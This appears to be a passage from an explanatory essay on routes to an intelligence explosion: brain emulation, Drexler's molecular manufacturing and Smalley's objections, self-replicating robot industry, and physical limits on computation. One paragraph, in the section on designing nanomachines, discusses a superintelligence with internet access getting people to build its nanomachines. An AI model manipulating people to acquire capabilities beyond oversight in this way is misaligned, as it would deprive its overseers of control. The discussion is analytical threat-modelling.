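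The emulation would also have to learn. Synapses change as people form memories, through chains of chemical reactions that take hours or days and are hard to observe in living tissue. If the model had the right connections but the wrong rules for changing them, it might remember its whole past but be unable to retain anything new. It could then answer questions about physics but not do a long research project. So the emulation that an intelligence explosion needs is harder to build than one that only talks like the original person.

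All of this assumes that a computer can reproduce whatever neurons do, which would be false if minds depended on noncomputable processes.

### Improvement without understanding

Emulation is unusual among the routes to an intelligence explosion because it might produce a machine as intelligent as a human before anyone knows how intelligence works. Researchers would copy the brain one neuron at a time, as someone might copy a book in a language they can't read. This raises the question of how such a mind could improve itself.

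The owners of a brain emulation could make some improvements without a theory of how thought works. They could buy more chips to run more copies, or to run them faster. They could also simplify the model. Because nobody knows which biological details matter, the first successful emulation would probably include many that don't. The owners could remove one detail at a time and check whether the emulation still thought and learned as well as before. If the first emulation needed 10²² calculations per second and a simplified one needed only 10¹⁸, the same computers could run 10,000 times as many copies, which would greatly expand the research workforce without making any individual more intelligent.

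Making individuals cleverer is harder, but trial and error might work. An emulation could make two sets of copies of itself, change something in one set, give both the same tests and keep the change if it helped. This could reveal even the effect of 0.3 IQ points that a biohacker could not detect. If a single test result typically varies by 5 points for unrelated reasons, using 5,000 copies in each set would reduce the uncertainty in the difference between the averages to about 0.1 points. The tests would take hours of the copies' time.

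Improving an emulated brain by trial and error would be difficult because there are so many possible changes. A human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, and most random changes to a working brain should do nothing or do harm. Emulated researchers could test changes much faster than natural selection did, and would do better to start with promising ones, such as changes that mimic the effects of genes that differ between people. Even so, there may be too few easily found improvements for the search to yield much.

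They would probably not stay ignorant for long. Neuroscientists can't record every neuron in a human brain, but in an emulation they could read all 86 billion at any moment. They could silence any group of cells, watch what happened, then restore the emulation to its earlier state and try again. Complete access doesn't guarantee understanding, since AI developers can read every number in their models and still can't explain much of what those models do. But this hasn't stopped them from making better ones.

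Emulated researchers could also work on ordinary AI instead of improving brains. If the human brain turned out to be too complicated to improve, a million copies of good computer scientists, each working many times faster than the original, could still look for a better design.

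## Nanotechnology and self-replicating machines

AI systems and brain emulations run on computers, so both depend on how fast computers can be made. The most ambitious kind of nanotechnology would build computers and even whole factories molecule by molecule, using machines that could also copy themselves. Ordinary robots and factories could multiply in the same way, though probably more slowly.

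### What faster manufacture adds to the loop

Faster manufacturing would supply more computers for training and running AI. If the computers were also denser, signals would travel shorter distances, which would help brain emulations run faster.

Faster manufacture also shortens the generation time. Suppose each pass around the loop takes three years to build a chip factory and three months to train a new model. If building the factory took a day instead, each pass would take just over three months, about a thirteenth as long. Only faster training could then shorten it much further.

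A factory does not make a mind more intelligent just by producing more computers, because someone also has to know how to turn computers into minds. A factory that made a billion pocket calculators an hour, for example, would not bring anyone closer to a thinking machine. AI developers have part of this knowledge, since larger training runs have produced more capable models.

### Drexler's molecular manufacturing

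The engineer Eric Drexler described self-copying molecular machines in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. His "assembler" is smaller than a cell and has a robot arm about a hundred atoms long. The arm follows instructions on a tape, pressing a few atoms against the object it is building until they bond, then moving to the next place. Drexler calculated that such an arm, fifty million times shorter than a human arm, could move back and forth about fifty million times as often.

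*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints Drexler's estimate of how fast a self-replicating nanomachine could copy itself. The machine would need several arms, a tape reader, equipment for processing chemicals and a simple computer. Drexler estimated that it would contain less than 150 million atoms, and rounded this up to a billion to be safe. If it placed a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion machines.

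In his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler designed a desktop factory instead. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, the factory has ten stages, each of which joins parts from the previous stage into larger ones. It would weigh about a kilogram, take in small organic molecules and produce about a kilogram of goods an hour. If it could make all of its own parts, it could copy itself in about an hour. Doubling every hour, one factory would become about 17 million in a day, weighing 17,000 tonnes in total, so raw materials and power would soon limit growth.

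Drexler also designed a mechanical computer for such a factory to build. It calculates with sliding rods about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) wide. A knob on one rod either blocks a second rod or lets it pass. This forms a logic gate, and combinations of these gates can carry out any logical operation. According to *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999), a computer with a million of these gates would fit into a cube 400 nanometres on a side. It would perform about a billion operations per second, ten times as many as a typical desktop computer of 1998, and use about 60 billionths of a watt.

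A billion of these computers would together perform 10¹⁸ operations per second, which Sandberg and Bostrom estimate is enough to emulate a human brain if the emulation models only the timing of each neuron's firing. They would take up about 0.06 cubic millimetres, less than a grain of sand, and use about 60 watts, three times as much as a brain. Removing that much heat from so small a space would be hard, and Drexler's cooling fluid would have to flow at nearly the speed of sound. Nobody has built such a computer. Freitas expects electronic devices of similar size to switch 1,000 to 10,000 times faster, because electrons are much lighter than the atoms in a moving rod. The rod computer would therefore be better for running many minds in a small space than for running one mind fast.

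### Smalley's objections

The best-known critic of the assembler was Richard Smalley, a chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents four letters in which the two men argued about whether such a machine is physically possible.

Smalley wrote in 2001 that an assembler would need several tiny fingers to control the atoms in a reaction. He argued that the fingers would be too fat, because they would be made of atoms and could not all fit into the space, and too sticky, because atoms would bond to them and could not be released. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machine would position whole reactive molecules, whose own bonds hold their atoms in place. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, and ribosomes,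 the molecular machines that build proteins, do precise chemistry without fingers.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but pointed out that enzymes work in water. Living things cannot make silicon crystals, steel, copper or titanium, so a machine that relied on enzymes could not make them either. Smalley asked Drexler to identify any kind of enzyme he had in mind that worked without water, since chemists had failed to find this chemistry for centuries.

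Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and mechanical arms would bring molecules together in the right position and keep others apart, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. He expected each device to perform about a million reliable reactions per second. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond by other methods, and he thought control over position would extend what those methods could do.

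In the last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together will usually cause a reaction, but rarely the one you want. He compared it to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. Guiding the atoms along the necessary path requires a large, carefully shaped group of other atoms, more or less an enzyme. He thought the list of reactions that would work by position alone must be "very, very short".

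By this point Drexler and Smalley agreed that fingers for single atoms would not work, and that cells already do precise construction at the molecular scale. They disagreed about how many reactions would work reliably outside water. A few reactions might be enough for self-replication, provided that together they could make every essential part of the machine. Smalley had not proved that the available reactions must fall short of this, and Drexler had calculations but no working machine.

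The forum discussion *For FAI* (2013) contains a later version of the same argument. One participant thought that living things show what molecular machines can realistically do. Living things assemble a few dozen standard units in water, use a lot of energy to repair themselves and make frequent mistakes, so that about a tenth of the large proteins in a human body have a wrong unit somewhere. Another participant replied that people who looked only at birds would not have expected jet aircraft. Engineers can use materials and energy sources that evolution never had, so molecular machines need not share the limits of living things. The reply is fair but gives no reason to think Drexler's particular design would work.

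### What researchers have built

The US National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) found that molecules could assemble themselves into useful materials and simple devices, and that manufacturers already relied on this. But simple self-assembly has no way to correct errors, and the chance of an error grows with the number of parts. Drexler hoped to keep errors to one in a trillion steps. If adding each atom took one step, about one in a thousand of his billion-atom replicators would contain an error at that rate. At one error in a million steps, each copy would contain about a thousand errors.

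The committee also described experiments in placing single atoms. Researchers had covered a silicon wafer with one layer of hydrogen atoms and removed chosen ones with an electric current from a very sharp tip. In 2004, an Australian project used this method to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal. The committee concluded that no basic physical law prevents patterning matter atom by atom, though these experiments were far too slow for industry. If the smallest details that chip factories could print kept halving in size every five years, those details would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years, around 2046.

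To make large objects cheaply, Drexler's factories would also have to be fast and waste almost no energy. According to the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the council wrote that the factories' reliability was very hard to predict and that no experiments seemed to exist that could support a prediction. It recommended doing such experiments, and the institute, which Drexler co-founded, welcomed the recommendation.

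Since then, researchers have made progress with several kinds of molecular parts:

- **DNA machines.** In 2006 Paul Rothemund folded long strands of DNA into chosen shapes. In 2010 a group led by Nadrian Seeman built a small assembly line out of DNA, in which a walking molecule passed three stations that could each give it a gold particle. Switching the stations on or off gave eight possible products.
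- **Designed proteins.** David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for using computers to design proteins that do not exist in nature.
- **Atom placement.** In 2016 physicists in Delft stored a kilobyte of data by moving single chlorine atoms around on a copper surface, which they had to keep at about −196 °C.

These results fit the route Drexler proposed in 2003, which begins with machines that assemble themselves in solution and uses them to build better ones. But none of these machines can make its own parts from simple chemicals. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026) still discussed molecular nanotechnology as a future technology, alongside spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light.

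### Robots that build robots

Machines can multiply without nanotechnology. A group of robots and factories replicates if together they can make every part of themselves, even if no single robot can copy itself. If robots did all the work of mining, construction and manufacturing, industry could grow as fast as the robots multiplied. This industrial explosion might happen in three stages:

1. AI directs human workers. Better instructions might double what each worker produces, better management might triple what companies produce, and office workers who moved to manual jobs might double the workforce. Together these changes would raise output about tenfold, but only once.
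2. Robots replace the human workers and start to build more robots and factories, so that growth no longer depends on the number of people.
3. The machines become smaller, because small machines can build copies of themselves faster. In the end this could lead to nanotechnology.

Today's factories give a rough estimate for the second stage. In 2022 American manufacturers used buildings and equipment worth about twice the value they added that year. If all the value added went into new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might reduce this to a year or less. A similar calculation for humanoid robots, which compares what a robot costs with the wages it could earn, gives an initial doubling time of about five months. The robots would then have to wait for new factories, so a year is more realistic. By comparison, the most recent doubling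 of the number of robots in the world took six years.

If robot technology never improved, each doubling would take the same time. But products usually become cheaper as industry makes more of them. In most industries, production has to double between one and ten times before the cost halves, and for robots the number might be between one and five. If robots cost half as much to build, the same industry can build them twice as fast.

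Energy would probably set the limit on Earth. Five per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth could power about 10¹⁴ humanoid robots at 100 watts each, the power a human body uses. At most roughly 100,000 exist today, so reaching that limit would take a billionfold increase, or about 30 doublings. The table shows how long those doublings would take if the first took a year.

| Doublings of production needed to halve the cost | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for 30 doublings | Length of the last doubling |
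|---|---|---|---|
| Cost never falls | 1.00 | 30 years | 1 year |
| 5 | 0.87 | 7.6 years | 6.6 days |
| 3 | 0.79 | 4.8 years | 11 hours |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 years | 0.06 seconds |

The bottom row is impossible, since no robot can build another in a fraction of a second. Some physical process would set a minimum doubling time, but a minimum of a week would increase the total in the third row only from 4.8 to 5.0 years, because the early doublings take most of the time.

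The calculation also assumes that everything the robots need becomes cheaper at the same rate. If mines or power stations improved more slowly than robots, growth would eventually slow to their pace. Shortages of raw materials could also slow growth, although people have usually found substitutes or better ways to mine.

### The chip production loop

An industrial explosion feeds back into intelligence when its factories make computers. Davidson and colleagues call this the chip production loop. Robots mine the raw materials, build chip factories and run them. The new chips train better AI, which designs better robots.

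This loop has the longest delay of the three they describe, because a new chip factory takes years to build. They also expect AI and robots to take it over last, since it involves many kinds of physical work and robotics has advanced slowly. Yet they think it is the most likely to sustain accelerating progress by itself, with a chance of about 80 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for software. They put the chance for all three loops together at about 90 per cent, again leaving out human obstacles.

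Their reason is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. The returns parameter for production therefore starts at about 1, which is the threshold, and even a small improvement in robot technology raises it further. Software has no such starting point, because twice as many researchers need not make twice as many discoveries. The argument depends on robots being able to build every machine in a chip factory, including the machines that make those machines. If people still had to make one essential part, its supply would limit the whole loop.

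A slow start could still lead to an explosion. In a scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software and better chip designs cannot keep progress accelerating, and AI improves at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 while industry expands. Progress then accelerates until effective compute doubles within months or less. In another scenario, software first improves by at least a factor of a million, and the resulting AI finds ways to build factories much faster.

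### How fast living things multiply

Living things show that some physical systems can copy themselves much faster than factories do. A population of the bacterium *E. coli* can double in about 20 minutes, and a population of rats in good conditions doubles in about six weeks.

Davidson and colleagues use fruit flies as a rough comparison for machines that produce computing power, because flies have brains. At 29 °C a fly takes seven days to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. If one pair produced 200 offspring, as their calculation assumes, there would be 202 flies after eight days. The population would have doubled between six and seven times, taking a little over a day each time. They call the calculation naive. It leaves out flies that die young, and it assumes a female lays 200 eggs in one day, twice their stated maximum. With 100 eggs there would be 102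 flies, and each doubling would take about 1.4 days.

The more important weakness is that a fly's brain, unlike a chip, is not a general-purpose computer, and a general-purpose computer may take longer to build. But Davidson and colleagues think it would be surprising if evolution had found the fastest possible way to make computing power.

Flies also need food that other organisms have made. A participant in the *For FAI* discussion pointed out that ordinary rock contains almost no usable chemical energy, so a machine that turned rock into copies of itself would need power from somewhere else. For reasons like this, Epoch AI calls comparisons with animals weak evidence. It prefers detailed designs, such as one by Damon Binder for a solar power system that robots could build. Binder found that the system could double in size within weeks.

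### Designing nanomachines without experiments

A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might design molecular machines faster than people could. Epoch AI quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thinks a large population of superhuman AIs would probably develop them within a year or two. But Epoch AI adds that almost nobody has worked out how hard such a technology is to develop, even for AIs as good as the best human experts.

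Part of the disagreement is about how much experimentation nanomachines would require. Yudkowsky has argued that a superintelligence with an internet connection could design self-replicating nanomachines and get people to make the first ones. The forum post *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* replies that the superintelligence would need good laboratories and many failed prototypes. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time, but only because other people have already tested every component. Nobody has a comparable set of tested parts for new kinds of nanomachine. The relevant laws of physics are well known, but exact simulations of large molecular systems take far too much computation.

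One commenter answered that people had used the same kind of argument in 2008 to claim that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold. AlphaFold 2, an AI program that is far from superintelligent, later learned to predict the shapes of most natural proteins. Designing molecules is also easier than predicting how natural ones behave, because a designer can choose molecules whose behaviour is easy to calculate. Others pointed out that approximate simulations often work well, and that a machine can have safety margins and spare parts in case some of the calculations are wrong.

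AlphaFold is good evidence that a computer can make some experiments unnecessary. But it learned from a large database of protein structures that biologists had measured over decades, and there is no similar database for machines that work without water. AlphaFold also still makes mistakes. A design that relied on hundreds of uncertain predictions would probably fail. If each of 100 predictions had an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, all of them would be right only 37 per cent of the time.

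The answer matters a lot to people who want to stop a dangerous AI, since they could refuse it access to a laboratory. It matters less for whether nanotechnology is possible, because a patient civilisation can do as many experiments as it needs. A hundred week-long rounds of experiments would take less than two years. Even the critical post predicts that an AI would eventually build nanomachines, if they are possible.

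### Whether an explosion needs nanotechnology

An intelligence explosion does not require nanotechnology. The software loop needs no new kind of hardware, and ordinary robots could greatly increase the number of chips. Even if Smalley was right that nobody can ever build an assembler, both routes remain possible.

Fast replication is not sufficient for an intelligence explosion either. Bacteria have copied themselves for billions of years without designing better bacteria. A civilisation with Drexler's factories could make as many computers as it liked and still not know how to use them to build or improve a mind.

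Molecular manufacturing could make an explosion possible in a world where the other routes fall just short. If software had poor returns, a very large supply of cheap computers could partly compensate. If brain emulation failed only because nobody could record enough neurons, devices small enough to sit beside each neuron might be able to record them. A world that rules out an explosion must therefore either prevent molecular manufacturing or have conditions in which even a nearly unlimited supply of machines would not make one possible.

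## Physical limits on computation and how far away they are

The laws of physics limit how much computing a machine can do with a given amount of energy, matter and time. Neither greater intelligence nor a factory that could place every atom could get round these limits. They therefore restrict how far machine intelligence and, more loosely, brains could improve.

### The limits and the laws behind them

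At present the most important limit is on energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. A bit of memory can be in either of two states, 0 or 1, and erasing it leaves it in the same state whichever it held before. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the total number of possible states to shrink, so it has to grow somewhere else, which happens when heat flows into the surroundings. The least heat per erased bit is

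E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a joule pays for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. The cost rises in proportion to temperature, so on a planet at 400 K, or 127 °C, it would be only a third higher.

Cooling the computer doesn't help on Earth. A machine at 30 K would give off a tenth as much heat per erasure as one at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would use up the whole saving by pumping that heat up to room temperature. In deep space the machine could radiate its heat away directly, but cold objects radiate very weakly. At 30 K, it would need more than 400 square metres of surface to get rid of 20 watts, the power a human brain uses.

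Landauer's limit concerns the energy a computer turns into heat, while the Margolus–Levitin theorem, from 1998, limits a computer's speed according to the energy it contains. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy can change into a fully distinguishable state at most 4E/h times a second, where h is Planck's constant, or about 6 × 10³³ times a second for each joule. A switch that works with one electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules) could therefore switch at most about 10¹⁵ times a second, while transistors in today's chips switch a few billion times a second.

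Hans Bremermann had reached a similar result in 1962 by counting all of a computer's mass as energy. His limit, mc²/h, is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram. No ordinary computer could come near it, because almost all the energy in ordinary matter is in the mass of its atomic nuclei, where the computer can't use it.

The Bekenstein bound, which Jacob Bekenstein derived from the thermodynamics of black holes, limits how much information a region can hold. A sphere of radius R and total energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For one kilogram in a sphere with a radius of 10 centimetres, this is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. A kilogram of water would store about 10²⁶ bits if each atom stored one. In the forum essay *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell estimates that the synapses in a human brain store about 10¹⁵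 bits.

The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a machine can work together. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to travel 10 centimetres, 43 milliseconds to travel the diameter of the Earth, and about 17 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit. A mind spread across a planet could have a vast memory, but it could not combine information from all its parts more than about 20 times a second.

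A computer must also get rid of its heat through its surface, which grows more slowly than its volume. Cannell calculates that a brain-sized object giving off 10 watts by radiation alone would settle at roughly the boiling point of water. At the same power, an object ten times narrower would reach about 1,180 K, and one a hundred times narrower about 3,750 K. A flowing coolant, such as blood in the brain, can carry away much more heat than radiation can, so this limit depends more on engineering than the others do.

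Yampolskiy (2015) argues in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that the amount of matter in the universe limits intelligence, since more complex systems need more parts. He adds that we are obviously far from that limit. The energy limit is much closer.

### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 0. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the gate has lost information. A reversible gate produces enough extra output to recover the inputs, and physics sets no minimum energy for running it.

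The extra outputs would soon fill the memory, and erasing them would use up the energy that the gates had saved. A reversible computer avoids this by finishing the calculation, copying the answer, and then running the calculation backwards. This returns the memory to its starting state without erasing anything, so only the copied answer eventually has to be erased.

In exchange, the computer needs more memory and about twice as many steps. It also has to run slowly. In typical designs, making each step take ten times as long cuts the energy it wastes to a tenth, but doing the same work in the same time then takes ten times as many devices. Correcting errors still erases some bits, so energy use never quite reaches zero.

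Michael Frank, who has spent much of his career on reversible computing, said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020) that the best designs would balance this overhead against the energy saved. He estimated that the field had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for ordinary computing. The lack of practical reversible computers is therefore weak evidence that nobody could build them.

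### How far chips are from the energy limit

Engineers measure a chip's efficiency in FLOP per joule, where a FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, converts Landauer's limit into this unit. An 8-bit multiplication turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it loses at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. Dividing 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule by 10 gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Forethought puts today's chips at about 10¹³, so the ceiling is about 3 million times higher, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

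Forethought's figure for today's chips is about right. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a peak of about 4 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second for Nvidia's H100, and the trade publication SIJ (2025) puts the power of such a processor at about 720 watts. Dividing the two gives 5.6 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. The H100 dates from 2022, and newer chips are more efficient, especially with 4-bit numbers. But chips rarely run at their peak. At the 40 per cent utilisation that Erdil and Besiroglu assume, the H100 performs about 2.2 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. Even if the true figure were ten times higher than Forethought's, the headroom would shrink only tenfold.

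The ceiling is less certain. An ordinary 8-bit multiplier contains several hundred logic gates, and most of them lose information. It could get down to 10 erasures per multiplication only if it performed nearly all of its intermediate steps reversibly. Forethought's estimate therefore assumes some reversible computing inside each multiplication, even though Forethought presents the estimate as a limit for non-reversible computing.

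*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that CMOS, the technology almost all chips now use, can reach at most 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips. The estimate adds up the energy that transistors and wires would need in the most efficient possible design. The table compares this result with Forethought's and with two intermediate cases, which assume a multiplier with 300 gates that each erase one bit.

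| Assumption | Ceiling in FLOP per joule | Orders of magnitude above 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible chip with present technology (Ho and colleagues) | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 2.7 |
| 300 gates, one electronvolt each | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 3.3 |
| 300 gates, each at Landauer's limit | 10¹⁸ | 5.0 |
| 10 erasures per operation (Forethought) | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 |
| Fully reversible computing | No fixed ceiling | Unknown |

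Chip designers can expect two or three orders of magnitude of improvement from current technology, but would need new kinds of devices to achieve the rest of the improvement that physics allows.

These figures also show how much power a brain emulation would use. One that models only the timing of neurons' firing, at 10¹⁸ operations per second, would use about 100 kilowatts on today's chips and 0.03 watts at Forethought's ceiling. One that also models the neurons' electrical activity in detail, at 10²², would use a gigawatt today and about 330 watts at the ceiling. One that tracks individual molecules, at 10⁴³, would use about a thousandth of the sun's total output even at the ceiling.

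### How many chips a planet could run

A civilisation that can't make its chips more efficient can still make more of them, as long as it has the energy to run them. Forethought starts from the share of the world's electricity that AI chips used in about 2025, which it puts at 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, and reaches its estimate in three steps:

1. AI's share of electricity could rise about 100-fold, to between 10 and 30 per cent.
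2. Solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together with the first step this makes 300,000, which Forethought rounds down to 5 orders of magnitude.
3. Capturing all of the sun's light in space would add another factor of a billion, or 9 orders of magnitude.

AI has used some of this headroom since then, but each doubling uses only 0.3 of an order of magnitude. The second step is the most demanding of those on Earth. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that humanity now uses energy equal to about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so 3,000 times as much would be about 30 per cent. Solar panels would have to cover a very large part of the planet's surface, including the oceans.

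A fixed supply of power can stop growth much sooner. Jafari and colleagues show how to derive limits on a facility's rate of improvement from its power, cooling and data bandwidth, and when those limits rule out runaway growth. A one-gigawatt data centre can do about 10²² FLOP per second with today's chips and could never exceed 3 × 10²⁸ at Forethought's ceiling, however capable its AI became.

Erdil and Besiroglu say that 10⁴⁰ FLOP a year seems feasible for the Earth as a whole if only fundamental physics sets the limit. They don't derive the figure, which amounts to about 3 × 10³² FLOP per second. At 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, that would take 10¹³ watts, less than humanity already uses. With today's chips it would take about 180 times the sunlight that reaches Earth, and with the best chips that Ho and colleagues think possible, about 40 per cent of that sunlight. So the estimate is modest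 if engineers can approach Landauer's limit, but probably out of reach otherwise.

Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that running a human brain for a year takes about 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, 10⁴⁰ FLOP a year would support 10¹⁷ virtual workers, about ten million times the world's population. If each worker also used as much energy as a person does now, the number supported would fall to between 1,000 and 10,000 times today's population. Even so, they consider it very unlikely that fundamental physical limits will prevent AI from causing explosive economic growth (more than 30 per cent a year) this century.

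### The software estimate

Forethought estimates that better software could add about 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute, or possibly more. Davidson and colleagues estimate 13, and Forethought agrees that its own figure would rise somewhat if it counted gains other than more efficient training. The software estimate is the largest of those for growth on Earth and has the least evidence behind it. The energy limit can be calculated from a law of physics, but nobody knows a comparable law for the minimum computation a mind needs to learn.

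Forethought instead compares machines with people. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second performs about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years. Forethought assumed that training GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10²⁹ operations, because this would put it as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. If each training operation were as useful as one of a brain's, the model would be 5 orders of magnitude less efficient at learning than a person.

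Forethought then adds between 4 and 10 orders of magnitude, because brains are probably far from the best possible learners. People spend little of their lives in focused study, learn little from much of what they see and hear, and can share what they know only through language. Evolution is a blind search under constraints such as skull size, and some people learn much better than others. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, and 12 is the midpoint of that range.

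Each step could be wrong by a lot. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider a higher estimate for the brain, 10¹⁶ operations per second, which would reduce the 5 orders of magnitude to 4. A model that knew far more than any person would be less wasteful than the comparison suggests. The comparison also leaves out evolution, which equipped the brain to learn before the person was born. The genome holds less than a gigabyte, so it can't contain much detailed knowledge, but it could contain a very good learning method that took an enormous search to find. The 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improving on the brain are an untested judgement.

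Some evidence compares how much data machines and people need to learn, but not how much computation. Cannell estimates that language models would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to reach roughly human performance. The gap is much smaller in the board game Go. By his count, AlphaZero matched human champions after about 40,000 games, about as many as a professional plays in ten years, though it considered at least ten times as many imagined positions per move as a professional does. Even if such comparisons show how far machines are behind people, they don't show how much better than people a learner could be.

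The difference between 5 and 12 orders of magnitude affects how far software alone could go. If each step as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 takes three orders of magnitude, 12 would allow four such steps and 5 would allow fewer than two.

Adding up Forethought's estimates gives an increase of 12 orders of magnitude from software alone, 18 with better chips as well, 23 with more chips on Earth, and 32 with all the sun's energy. More cautious figures of 5 for software, 2 for chips and 5 for production on Earth would still add up to 12, a trillionfold increase. But a civilisation would then have to get much of that increase by building factories and power stations, which is slower than writing software. A feedback loop with less room for improvement also has less time to accelerate.

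### Brains and Landauer's limit

A brain uses about 20 watts at a body temperature of 310 K. At Landauer's limit, that power would allow about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. The brain's synapses perform perhaps 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second. If each operation needed only 10 erasures, the brain would use roughly a million times more energy than the limit requires.

By this count, the brain does between 5 × 10¹² and 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, about the same as a modern chip. The comparison is rough because a synapse also stores information and changes as the brain learns, while a chip uses extra energy to move data to and from its memory.

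When Open Philanthropy was estimating how much computation would match a brain, it asked several scientists how far the brain is from Landauer's limit. David Wolpert expected it to be very far, since a neuron uses complicated machinery just to send a single bit along its axon, the fibre that carries its signals (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020). Jess Riedel gave the example of the nerves that make a leg kick, which use much more energy than the few bits in the message require, partly because a large system with many moving parts needs redundancy (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020).

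These scientists found Landauer's limit useful mainly as a cap on how much computation the brain could be doing. Notes from Open Philanthropy's conversation with a Professor Kaplan compare this to using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in an American election. The limit is valid, but the true number is probably far below it.

### Cannell's case for the efficient brain

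Cannell argues that the brain is nearly as energy-efficient as any practical computer could be. If he is right, machines will match the brain only when their hardware has nearly stopped improving, which leaves little room for a sudden explosion. If the brain were a million times less efficient than it could be, he would expect perhaps two more decades of hardware progress after machines matched it, which an intelligence explosion could compress into a much shorter time.

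His argument about energy has three parts:

- Reliable bits cost more than Landauer's minimum. At room temperature the minimum is about 0.02 electronvolts, but a switch that used so little would be wrong almost half the time. With 0.1 electronvolts it would be wrong 1 per cent of the time, and with a full electronvolt practically never.
- Sending a bit along a wire costs energy for every nanometre. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiny tiles, each of which must spend at least one bit's worth of energy to pass the signal on. This gives 10 to 100 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule) per millimetre, which matches real chips. For the brain's wiring it gives 0.1 to 1 watt.
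- Synapses do more than simple switches. Cannell thinks the larger ones perform the equivalent of an 8-bit multiplication with analogue signals. To make such a signal precise enough, a synapse has to move about 100,000 charged particles. For the whole brain, this adds another 0.1 to 1 watt.

Cannell takes the brain to use 10 watts, which by this reckoning puts it within about a factor of ten of its practical limit. He also estimates that the graphics chips of 2021 could improve by only one or two more orders of magnitude, which agrees fairly well with Ho and colleagues' later result.

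Cannell explains the brain's slowness in the same way. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, roughly a million times slower than a chip's clock. An equally efficient artificial brain would use 10 kilowatts if it ran 1,000 times faster, and 10 megawatts if it ran a million times faster. At the size of a human brain, the 10-megawatt version would have to give off more heat per unit area than the surface of the sun. He argues that, with a fixed supply of energy, a large slow memory is more useful to a mind than a small fast one.

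### The replies

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the forum user DaemonicSigil, disputes all three parts of the energy argument. A reliable bit does need a high energy barrier, but a machine can recover most of that energy afterwards and has to lose only kT ln 2. Computers can also multiply digitally instead of with analogue signals, and the minimum energy loss for a digital 8-bit multiplication is below 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analogue version. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

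In the comments on that post, Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers, which don't recover the energy in their bits, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. He doubted that reversible computers would ever be practical at room temperature. The objections therefore succeed against a claim about thermodynamics, but not against one about the machines people know how to build. DaemonicSigil's 0.32 electronvolts has the same weakness as Forethought's 10 erasures, because a conventional multiplier loses many more bits during the calculation.

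Wires are a better test because Cannell's limit is supposed to hold for ordinary wires. The physicist Steven Byrnes explains in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that a transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a signal of about 0.7 millivolts is enough to carry a bit along a wire. The energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the voltage. Because chips run their wires at the same voltage as their transistors, the wires lose up to a million times more energy than necessary.

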